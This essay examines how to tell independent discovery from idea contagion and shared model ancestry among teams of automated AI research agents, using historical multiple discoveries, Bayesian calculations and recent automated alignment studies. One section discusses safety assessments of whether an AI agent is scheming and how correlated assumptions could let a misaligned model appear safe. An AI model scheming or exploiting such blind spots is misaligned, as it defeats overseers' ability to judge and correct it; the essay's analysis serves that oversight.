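# Telling independent discovery from idea contagion among automated AI researchers

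## What has to be told apart, and why it matters

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports findings with little human direction. Companies and universities now run teams of these agents on problems ranging from pure mathematics to AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Agents in a team often report the same finding. Their agreement may be good evidence that the finding is true if they worked separately, since researchers who go wrong separately usually go wrong in different ways. It may be almost no evidence if the agents read one another's notes, run on the same underlying model, or relied on the same faulty test. Anyone who acts on such findings, for instance to decide whether a new AI system is safe to release, needs to know why the agents agreed.

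### How a team of automated researchers works

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents, all copies of the company's model Claude. Each had its own sandbox, a closed-off workspace where it could write and run code. The agents shared a forum for posting findings, a code store, and a remote server that scored their submissions. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the same work by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, adds that the team kept the logs outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

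A second Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), describes the routine in more detail. Five agents work in parallel on one fault at a time, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. Before they start, four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a survey. Each researcher reads the survey and the leaderboard, which ranks all methods so far by score, searches the web, and writes up its preferred method as a short paper. Once a monitoring model has approved the code, the agent trains a small model for about half an hour and sends it to a separate evaluator. The result goes onto the forum with a snapshot of the code, and the agent starts again in a new session, keeping only a memory file.

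So separate workspaces keep the agents' files and processes apart, but ideas still pass between agents constantly. The designers want this, because agents that can see one another's results build on them instead of repeating them. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when they had it. The comparison is only suggestive, because there was just one run with the forum and one without.

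Other teams share at least as much. In *AutoScientists* (2026), every agent reads the task, the current best solution and the earlier forum posts at the start of each discussion phase. *Agora* (2026) reports on 13 agents that worked for nearly 12 days on a common record kept in Git, a version-control system. They made 1,703 contributions, and accounts other than the original author's carried out 165 verifications. These verifications are useful, but a verifier that works from the same record as the author provides a weaker check than one that hasn't seen that record.

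### Three causes of convergence besides chance

Convergence means that two or more researchers report the same finding, whatever the cause. Some convergence happens by chance. For example, if a question has only two possible answers, two agents that guess at random will agree half the time.

Independent discovery means reaching a finding without having been influenced by another researcher's work on it. When several agents report the same finding, each may have discovered it independently because the evidence led them there. In that case, their reports match because the finding is true.

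Contagion is convergence that happens because a finding, or a hint of it, passed from one researcher to another. For example, one agent posts that a method works, and a second agent reads the post and then reports the same finding.

Shared ancestry is convergence between researchers that had no contact but have the same model, training data, prompt, literature or test. If a scoring script contains a bug that favours long answers, five agents that cannot communicate can each conclude that long answers are better. Each discovery is independent in the sense just defined, but all five are wrong. A reader therefore needs to know what the agents had in common, as well as whether they copied each other.

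In practice the causes mix. An agent may pick up a hint on the forum and then test it properly. Its report is then weaker evidence than one from an agent that never saw the hint, but stronger than one that only repeats it. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) says "Independence is not binary" and gives the examples of two reviewers that share a base model, two simulations that share assumptions about the mechanism, and a replication that reuses the original protocol and analysis.

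### Two identical essays

In his 1980 essay *Probabilistic Causality*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon imagines two students, Smith and Jones, who submit identical term papers for the same class. If a careful investigation establishes that neither copied from the other, we look for a common cause rather than accept coincidence. Salmon suggests that both plagiarised a paper in the fraternity's file. The students may have submitted their papers on quite different dates, provided there is no direct causal connection between the two submissions.

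Salmon took the reasoning from Hans Reichenbach, whose principle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states as follows. Suppose that events A and B are positively correlated, so that p(A and B) > p(A)p(B), and that neither causes the other. Then they have a common cause C that makes them conditionally independent:

p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

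The same equation holds when C is absent. Someone who already knows whether C occurred learns nothing more about B from hearing that A occurred.

The common cause C can be the truth of a finding, as when two competent agents measure a real effect and the effect causes both reports. But C can also be a prompt, a much-cited paper or a bug in a shared test, and the correlation between the reports looks the same in every case. Sober recounts in *Common Cause Explanation* that Salmon used the principle to argue for a version of scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it is, and that Bas van Fraassen objected to the principle in this form. Truth explains a match well only to the extent that it determines the answer. No teacher would take the two students' matching essays as a sign that the essay was right, because the subject allows a thousand different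 essays and the facts cannot explain why both students chose the same words. If two students both answer 391 when asked for 17 × 23, the arithmetic is enough to explain the match, without a fraternity file.

Salmon also reports Ellis Crasnow's counterexample to Reichenbach's formulas. Brown usually takes the 8.30 bus to work. On some mornings he takes the 7.30, and on exactly those mornings he finds fresh coffee and a visitor waiting. The earlier bus ride satisfies the equations for a common cause of the coffee and the visitor, but it causes neither. Both result from an appointment that Brown's secretary made by telephone the day before. An investigator of AI agents can similarly mistake a shared citation for the cause of the agents' agreement. If all the agents that agree cite one paper, the paper may be the source of their answer, or a hint in the prompt may have settled the answer before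 they added the citation. Salmon's remedy was to trace the physical process from cause to effect instead of relying on probabilities alone. Doing this for automated researchers requires a provenance record of what each researcher was, what it had access to, and when it read and wrote each thing.

### Routes of influence

Ideas spread most obviously when one agent reads another's work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from EinsteinArena, a public platform where agents work on open mathematical problems. One agent took another's nearly valid arrangement of spheres from the site and refined it into a valid record. Contagion was useful there, but it does harm when agents pass on a conclusion without checking it. Herding means following what others have chosen or reported, whether or not doing so is rational.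 An information cascade is a special case in which each newcomer rationally follows the earlier choices and ignores its own evidence, so the agreement of many agents may rest on the evidence of the first few.

Shared prompts and literature can lead agents to the same ideas without any contact between them. In a study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy followed the approach of a single earlier paper. The study attributes such convergence to the dominant literature, but the agents could also read one another's work, so the literature may not explain all of it.

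Copies of a model have the same habits and blind spots because they share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Using models from several companies reduces this problem less than one might hope. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences.

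Training on earlier outputs carries a finding from one generation of models to the next. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) warns that papers written by AI systems can return as citations or fine-tuning data. Chauhan calls it "replication laundering" when a claim from such a paper comes back looking like confirmation of itself. Chauhan presents this as a risk whose preconditions exist, but does not say that current systems have already produced it.

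A rumour can influence research without conveying a method. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company began the effort after its researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. News that a problem can be solved changes how people spend their effort. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who with colleagues solved a second problem using techniques similar to those in an earlier OpenAI result, told an interviewer that once something looks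 possible "you're willing to try a bit harder".

### What five reports are worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on the cause. Suppose an agent reports a certain finding with probability 0.6 if the finding is true and 0.2 if it is false. Before any report arrives, the finding has a 10% chance of being true, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. A report is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 times as probable if the finding is true as if it is false, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

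Now five agents work on the question and all five report the finding.

| Assumption about the five reports | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the finding is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.6⁵ = 0.0778 | 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 | 243 | 96% |
| One report and four copies | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| 90% chance of the former, 10% of the latter | 0.130 | 0.0203 | about 6.4 | 42% |

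Multiplying the five probabilities is valid only if the reports have no common cause other than the truth of the finding, which is Reichenbach's condition again. If four of the agents copied, the five reports count as only one, and the reader is back at 25%.

The bottom row is the most important. The reader is 90% confident that the agents worked separately, yet their agreement still loses most of its value as evidence. If the finding is false, all five agents will report it about three times in 10,000 when they work separately, and two times in ten when four of them copy the first. So even though the reader gives copying only a 10% chance, it accounts for almost 99% of the cases in which all five agents report something false.

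More agreement does not fix this. With ten unanimous agents and the same 10% suspicion, the likelihood ratio falls to about 3.3. If each agent has a 60% chance of reporting a true finding, ten independent agents would all report it only 0.6% of the time, so unanimity suggests copying. The number of silent agents also matters. Each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. If five out of ten independent agents report the finding, the combined ratio is 7.6 and the chance that the finding is true is 46%.

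A defective test that all five agents use does the same damage as the copying in the example. If the test would give all five the same answer whatever the truth, running it five times provides no more evidence than running it once.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the weight of combined evidence

How much this matters depends on the kind of question. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people recognise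 a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Supervision is a problem for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Once a computer has checked a proof, a second team with the same theorem adds practically nothing to anyone's confidence in it. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on open mathematical conjectures, requires them to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was also checked in Lean, which took another model 17 more hours. Whether a second team worked separately still matters for credit, which is the subject of the dispute over the Navier–Stokes result.

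Benchmark scores are clear-cut, but the conclusions people want to draw from them usually are not. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, and the improvement was within the noise. Every agent could have correctly agreed on the original score even if the method was no good elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from designing the benchmarks and metrics. He groups the design work with conceptual, judgement-driven research and says it is often the hardest part of current empirical work.

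The judgement that a model is safe is at the far end. Bowkis and colleagues call it an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers cannot measure this probability directly, because they cannot put a capable model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They must instead combine many imperfect results from proxies, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internal workings, into one judgement, so agreement has to count as substantial evidence.

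In a hypothetical case, ten papers by AI agents each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Treated as independent, the ten results together make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might assume the "persona selection model", a framework for understanding how agents behave. If the framework is wrong, all ten results are undermined, and the true probability of scheming is much higher than the combined results suggest. This can happen even if no paper contains an error beyond its stated uncertainty.

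In an invented example, a reader begins with a 20% suspicion that the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is three times as probable if the agent is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers would reduce the suspicion to about 1 in 240,000. But if there is a one in ten chance that the papers' common assumption is false, and all ten tests would then have been reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming, the suspicion cannot fall below 2%, however many more papers make the same assumption.

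Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlated uncertainty. First, the agents share weights, architectures, training data and training pressures, so agents trained against the same reward model (the system that scores their answers during training) inherit its biases. Second, human reviewers share biases, and errors that fit those biases pass review together. Third, the research process gives everyone the same assumptions, methods and concepts. The last two sources also apply to human science. Bowkis and colleagues argue from the agents' common origins that automated research will be more correlated than human science, but they do not measure the size of the effect.

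Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique. Others don't show up when papers are compared in pairs. If someone tosses two coins and records whether they match, any two of the three resulting facts are independent, but any two also determine the third. Bodies of evidence can have the same structure. The links can also change suddenly if a new model acquires an ability that many papers had assumed models lacked. One could keep the structure simple by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but the result would then depend on that agent's judgement.

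In most sciences, time helps correct mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until later experiments and theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on the same correction, because an overconfident safety assessment may lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

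## How often human researchers make the same discovery separately

Historians and sociologists have long counted discoveries that two or more people made separately, which they call multiples. They call a discovery made by only one person or team a singleton. Counts of multiples show how often people reach the same result without copying each other, and most of the arguments over how to count them also apply to AI agents. The counts are not enough to determine how often AI agents will reach the same result, though, because copies of one model have more in common than two human researchers do.

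### Lists of multiples and the case for inevitability

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus separately. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. For example, Joseph Swan would still have made a light bulb if Thomas Edison had died young.

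The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He treated multiples as normal and singletons as the exception, reversing the usual view. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". In his view, a singleton is usually a multiple that was cut short because one team published and the others dropped the work or never started it. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers scientists' concern for priority one of Merton's more plausible arguments, since they would have little reason to hurry if they did not expect someone else to make the same discovery. Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

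Multiples in Merton's sense need not be close in time. *Revolutions in Chemistry* quotes him as saying that simultaneous discovery is "only the limiting case", and that discoveries far apart in time can belong to the same stage of knowledge. But a longer gap makes copying harder to rule out, because the earlier work has had more chances to reach the later discoverer.

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that all such lists show only that multiples are possible, not how common they are, because the compilers never surveyed ideas in general. Merton (1963) conceded something similar in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so a discovery is "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody has specified well. If each scientist who tries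 has a 10% chance of success, ten separate attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and thirty give 96%. Merton concluded that a funder who allows only one team per problem, to avoid duplication, may get no solution.

### The chance model

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could lead researchers to make many of the same discoveries separately. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each grabbing for one apple on a tree that holds 1,000. The apples represent possible discoveries, and each grab represents a successful attempt at one. Because the men cannot see, several grab for the same apple while other apples are left untouched.

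The Poisson distribution describes this situation. If possible discoveries attract μ successful attempts on average, the probability that a particular one attracts exactly k is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, the probability of no successful attempt is e^(−1), or 0.368, and the probability of exactly one is also 0.368. The probability of two or more is therefore 1 − 0.736 = 0.264. So about 37% of the possible discoveries are never made, 37% are singletons and 26% are multiples. People see only the 63% that someone made, and 0.264 / 0.632, or about 42%, of those are multiples.

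This is a very high rate of multiple discoveries, given that no discovery was inevitable. Over a third of the possible discoveries were never made, even though there were as many successful attempts as possible discoveries.

Price compared the model with 264 multiples that Merton had collected. The table scales the Poisson prediction for μ = 1 to the same total.

| Number of separate discoverers | Merton's multiples | Poisson prediction |
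|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

The match is good for groups of two to four, which make up most of the list, but poor for large groups. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own work, that a Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1979 he examined 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and compared individual genius, the *zeitgeist* (the general state of knowledge and interest at the time) and chance as explanations. He found that chance was the best explanation, followed by the zeitgeist.

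### What the fit leaves open

Price's model undermines the argument that multiples show discoveries are inevitable, because a process that leaves 37% of discoveries unmade can produce the observed pattern. This doesn't show that real discovery works that way. The lists contain only discoveries with two or more discoverers, and nobody can count the unmade ones, so the 37% comes from the formula, not from observation. Simonton encountered the same problem when he built six computer simulations with different features, such as scientists telling one another about successes and failures, or some discoveries being easier than others. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but differed in how many discoveries were never made.

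Chance and the state of knowledge are compatible explanations. The formula takes μ, the average number of successful attempts at a discovery, as given, and the state of knowledge largely determines that average. Before the telescope existed, for example, the average for Jupiter's moons was zero. The formula also doesn't distinguish copying from independent discovery, because if one researcher follows another to a discovery, the list still shows two discoverers.

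In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner tried to add communication to the model. In the simple Poisson model, one success has no effect on the chance of another, but in real science researchers learn from publications that a discovery has already been made. Brannigan and Wanner therefore fitted a "contagious" Poisson distribution, in which each discovery changes the probability of the next. The term is unfortunate here because it covers changes in either direction. They argued for negative contagion, meaning that each discovery makes a repeat less likely, not that ideas spread from one researcher to another.

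Simonton replied that the data hardly distinguish the two models. A simple Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. Negative contagion pushes the variance below the mean, and positive contagion pushes it above. In the historical lists the variance and mean are nearly equal, so the models make almost the same predictions, including that more than a third of discoveries are never made. The small contagion effect he found was positive in all three data sets he examined, whereas Brannigan and Wanner's account requires a negative one.

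That reply is strong against their particular model, but it does not show that communication had no effect. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have an average of 0.5 successful attempts each and the other half have 1.5. The overall mean is still 1, but the variance rises from 1 to 1.25. This extra variance looks like positive contagion, even though no researcher has influenced another. Differences in difficulty and popularity could therefore hide a real negative effect of publication. They may also explain the large groups in Merton's list that the simple model misses.

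A change in US patent rules provides better evidence. In 2000 the patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues (2020), whose work Clancy describes, compared applicants from just before and just after the change. Earlier disclosure led to 5–15% fewer later applications that conflicted with pending ones. So Brannigan and Wanner were right that communication prevents some repetition, though in this case it didn't prevent most of it.

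### What counts as the same discovery

These counts assume that the people on the list discovered the same thing. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many of Ogburn and Thomas's inventors had produced only the same general kind of thing. For example, historians credit Edison, Swan and Alexander Lodygin with the light bulb, but their lamps differed in construction. The wider the categories, the more inventions are counted as multiples.

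The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in 1983. He would credit people with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work, and not a remark that looks important because of someone else's later work. By this test, he argued, neither Michał Kalecki nor the economists of the Stockholm School had independently discovered the theory in John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*, although both are standard examples of independent discovery. Thomas Kuhn had met the same difficulty earlier with the conservation of energy, which he studied before he turned to scientific paradigms (Painter and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*). He found that the supposed co-discoverers had mostly said different things, which only later readers recognised as parts of one principle.

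Patinkin's test can be too strict for judging evidence. If one agent mentions in an appendix that longer answers score higher, and another reports this as its main finding, the appendix still has some value as a check. But the objection shows why anyone who counts agreement should **decide how specific a match must be before looking at the reports**. Suppose a problem has five approaches, each with twenty variants. Two agents that each choose a variant at random will pick the same approach 20% of the time and the same variant 1% of the time. A reader who decides afterwards which of these counts as "the same finding" can make the measured rate of agreement twenty times higher by counting approaches instead of variants.

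The criterion should specify the topic, the direction of the effect, its approximate size and the conditions under which it holds. "Filtering the training data affects sycophancy" is a poor criterion, because an agent that found that filtering reduces sycophancy and one that found that it increases it would both satisfy it.

Even a highly specific match can arise without copying. The Japanese mathematician Seki Takakazu and the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli both found the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers, which begins 1, 1/2, 1/6 (in one convention). Their books appeared in 1712 and 1713, after both men had died. Historians who have considered possible contacts between Japan and Europe regard the discoveries as independent. The mathematics is enough to explain the match, as it is for the two students who both answer 391.

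### Measured rates in modern science

Unlike the lists, surveys also count researchers who were not beaten to a discovery, so they can be used to estimate a rate. In the spring of 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had ever "anticipated" them, which scientists now call being scooped. According to Clancy, 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project and the risk was constant, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Even at that low rate, a scientist would have a 63% chance of having been scooped at least once after about forty projects.

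Hagstrom had to rely on what scientists told him, and Merton gives reasons to be cautious about their reports. Merton noticed that when a biography describes a scientist as indifferent to priority, a dispute over priority often appears a few pages later. Harvey Cushing described the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority, but a letter appears about twenty pages later in which Halsted says he anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. Scientists who care this much about priority may see anticipation where an outsider would see two different results.

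Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2020) avoided the problem by using records from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. When a team has a model that fits its X-ray data, it normally submits the model to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. The deposits therefore show which teams had finished the same work before either could read the other's paper. In data from 1999 to 2017, Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins involved such a multiple. They chose to count closely related proteins as matches, as well as identical ones. A confidential deposit does not rule out gossip at a conference, but it is much better evidence than a scientist's recollection.

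Painter and colleagues, Michaël Bikard (2020), and Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) each used a different kind of match. The table gives the results as Clancy reports or derives them.

| Study | What counted as a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | A scientist reports that others anticipated a project | about 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | Teams separately deposit closely related protein structures | 2.9% of proteins |
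| Painter and colleagues | Two or more papers introduce the same lasting technical term in the same year | 5.6% of new terms |
| Bikard | Later papers repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side | 0.03% of papers |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | The patent office rules on who invented first | 0.02% of applications |

Definitions explain at least as much of the difference between the rows as fields do. The 5.6% figure (197 of 3,488 terms) is probably too high, because one author can introduce a term in two papers. Bikard's method misses many multiples because it requires each paper to have at least five citations, and enough later papers with full text available to show the pair cited together. Patent rulings cover only the cases that reached a formal decision. Clancy settles on 2–3% for academic papers, which seems reasonable for an ordinary project, though the rate can vary.

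Price's model gives a rate of 42%, assuming an average of one successful attempt per possible finding. If the same formula applied to ordinary research, a rate of 3% would require about 0.06 successful attempts per possible finding, and 94% of possible findings would go unmade. Part of the difference arises because historical lists include rediscoveries made years apart, whereas the modern studies mostly count people who were working at the same time. The rest probably arises because historians list discoveries that are already considered important, and important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with multiple discoverers received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. Hill and Stein could also predict which structures would attract the most teams from facts available beforehand, such as whether a protein occurs in humans. The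 most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

Clancy calculates that if the chance of rediscovery stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else makes a given discovery within twenty years. At 10% a year, his guess for important ideas, that falls to 12%. A team of AI agents that all receive the same well-known problem is much closer to the high end of this range, so matches among them would be unsurprising even without copying.

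The probability that a particular match is independent depends as much on the rate of copying as on the rate of multiples, so a base rate of 3% does not give that probability by itself. At that rate, about 30 of 1,000 findings have a separate second discoverer. If copying produces another 10 matches, three-quarters of all the matches are independent, but if it produces 270, only a tenth are. Human history provides little evidence about how often one AI agent will repeat another's claim.

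### Isolation also changes the questions

The First World War was a rough experiment in what happens when scientists cannot read one another's work, because journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell 85% from its pre-war level, and that the titles of the two sides' papers grew steadily less similar until the war ended. Clancy takes this as a sign that the two communities began to work on different things instead of making the same discoveries in parallel.

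Borjas and Doran (2012) document a similar case in mathematics during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a great deal of work on such problems.

Neither episode shows that isolated scientists reach different answers, because we can tell a paper's topic from its title but not whether its conclusion agrees with anyone else's. The scientists may have asked different questions. Researchers who separate two groups of AI agents to see whether they agree need to give both groups the same question, or a lack of matches will mean very little.

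### Separate researchers who made the same mistake

Scientists often treat multiples as confirmation. *Researchers aren't the story* (2025), for example, says that simultaneous discoveries support the validity, robustness and generalisability of phenomena. Merton agreed that multiples confirm the truth of a discovery, but added that "on occasion errors have been independently arrived at". He gave no example there, but the search for element 61 is a good one.

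By 1914 Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements had shown that element 61, between neodymium and samarium, was missing from the periodic table. Chemists had good reason to look for it in minerals containing those two elements. In Florence, Luigi Rolla and Lorenzo Fernandes believed they had found it, and in 1924 they deposited a sealed account with the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome. Two years later B. Smith Hopkins and his colleagues at the University of Illinois announced that they had discovered the element and named it illinium. Rolla and Fernandes then made their sealed account public and claimed priority for the element, which they called florentium.

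The sealed account is strong evidence that the Italians did not take their claim from the Americans, but both groups were wrong. Every isotope of element 61 is radioactive, and the longest-lived has a half-life of less than eighteen years, so the minerals the chemists were processing contained practically none of it. The faint spectral lines they attributed to the new element came from other substances in their samples.

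The knowledge both groups shared explains why they were looking and helps explain why both thought they had succeeded. They expected an element in that position, used similar material and relied on spectra that impurities could imitate. In the terms used for AI agents, this was shared ancestry. Another laboratory with the same expectation and the same kind of test could easily have claimed the element too, under a third name. Some chemists, including Wilhelm Prandtl in Munich, searched and found nothing, and their failures deserved more weight than they got beside two announcements of success. In 1945 chemists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took a different route and finally identified element 61, now called promethium, by separating it from the products of uranium fission in a nuclear reactor.

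## How often separate AI agents reach the same result

The 2–3% rate at which human researchers duplicate one another's work does not apply to AI agents, because copies of one model have the same weights, and usually the same prompt, tools, literature and test as well. Human researchers have less in common. Even the two groups of chemists who wrongly claimed to have discovered element 61 had different training, colleagues, equipment and samples.

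The main remaining difference between copies is chance. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies may draw different tokens early on and end up with different plans, because each continues from its own text. But both draw from the same probabilities, so if the model strongly favours one approach, most copies will choose it.

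Suppose a problem has twenty possible approaches. Two researchers who choose at random will pick the same one 5% of the time. Now suppose a model picks its favourite with probability 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 evenly among the other nineteen. Two copies that never communicate will match with probability

0.8² + 19 × (0.2 / 19)² ≈ 0.64

In a team of nine copies, about seven would choose the favourite. A match that would be surprising between two people may therefore be normal between two copies of a model. The strength of a model's preferences depends on the task, so researchers have to measure them for each task. Most measurements so far cover the methods agents choose rather than the conclusions they reach, but agents that apply the same method to the same data will often report the same finding.

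### Nine agents with and without assigned directions

Wen and colleagues measured how widely their agents' ideas varied. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Two of the human researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

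The experiment compared two teams of nine agents. In the directed team, each agent started from a different research direction, vague enough to leave the concrete ideas to the agent. The undirected team had no assigned directions. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other".

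As a measure of diversity, Wen and colleagues used Shannon entropy. If a share pᵢ of the agents is working on family i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For nine agents split 5-2-2 among three families, this gives 5/9 × 0.848 + 2 × (2/9 × 2.170) ≈ 1.44. The table also lists the chance that two randomly chosen agents are in the same family, which is easier to interpret.

| How nine agents are spread | Entropy in bits | Chance that two agents match |
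|---|---|---|
| All in different families | 3.17 | 0% |
| 3-3-3 | 1.58 | 25% |
| 5-2-2 | 1.44 | 33% |
| 8-1 | 0.50 | 78% |
| All in one family | 0 | 100% |

The undirected agents soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. The directed agents stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

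The measure is coarse because two agents in the self-training family may be testing quite different things, and counting families doesn't show whether the agents' conclusions agree. Entropy also depends on the number of agents (five can reach at most 2.32 bits), so it can decline somewhat just because agents finish and leave. Wen and colleagues dropped the late points at which fewer than five agents remained, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

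### Contagion or shared ancestry

Both teams seem to have had the shared forum, which Wen and colleagues describe as part of their general set-up. The collapse could therefore have happened because each agent would have chosen self-training by itself, or because one agent posted an early success and the others followed. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it had no team without a forum.

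Each condition also had only one team. Wen and colleagues calculated their 90% confidence bands by resampling individual agents, which treats the nine agents as independent observations. If the agents influenced one another, their results provide less information than those of nine independent agents would, and the bands are too narrow.

Some evidence for shared ancestry comes from the system's development. Before settling on vague directions, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific research ideas. That pool was also heavily skewed towards directions such as self-training, although no agent had yet run an experiment or posted a result. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not eliminate it. This suggests that Claude favours self-training on this problem even without a forum. The evidence is informal. It comes from development logs that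 Wen and colleagues did not validate at full scale, and ideas generated in one session can influence later ideas in the same session. Still, I would expect a team without a forum to have crowded into self-training too, though perhaps more slowly.

Assigning agents different directions does not always keep their work different. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the paper on the five-agent teams described earlier, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. They did seven runs with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for those with a single idea, but the difference disappeared within about twenty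 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three types were near 0.4 bits.

These figures cover roughly the last eleven methods a team proposed, so they can't be compared with Wen and colleagues' figures, which cover what the agents were doing at one moment. If ten of eleven methods belong to one family, the entropy is 0.44 bits, so these teams had almost no variety left. Chen and colleagues had told the agents that they could abandon an assigned idea if another clearly worked better, and the agents could see on the leaderboard which methods scored well. A team may have good reason to converge this way, but its agents' later agreement no longer comes from separate judgements.

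Even a very early match can be hard to explain. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 that spent 104 hours turning a small, raw language model into a general assistant. The agents could choose from 447 datasets. Within the first hour, all four picked the same collection of reasoning examples as their largest source, and it made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture.

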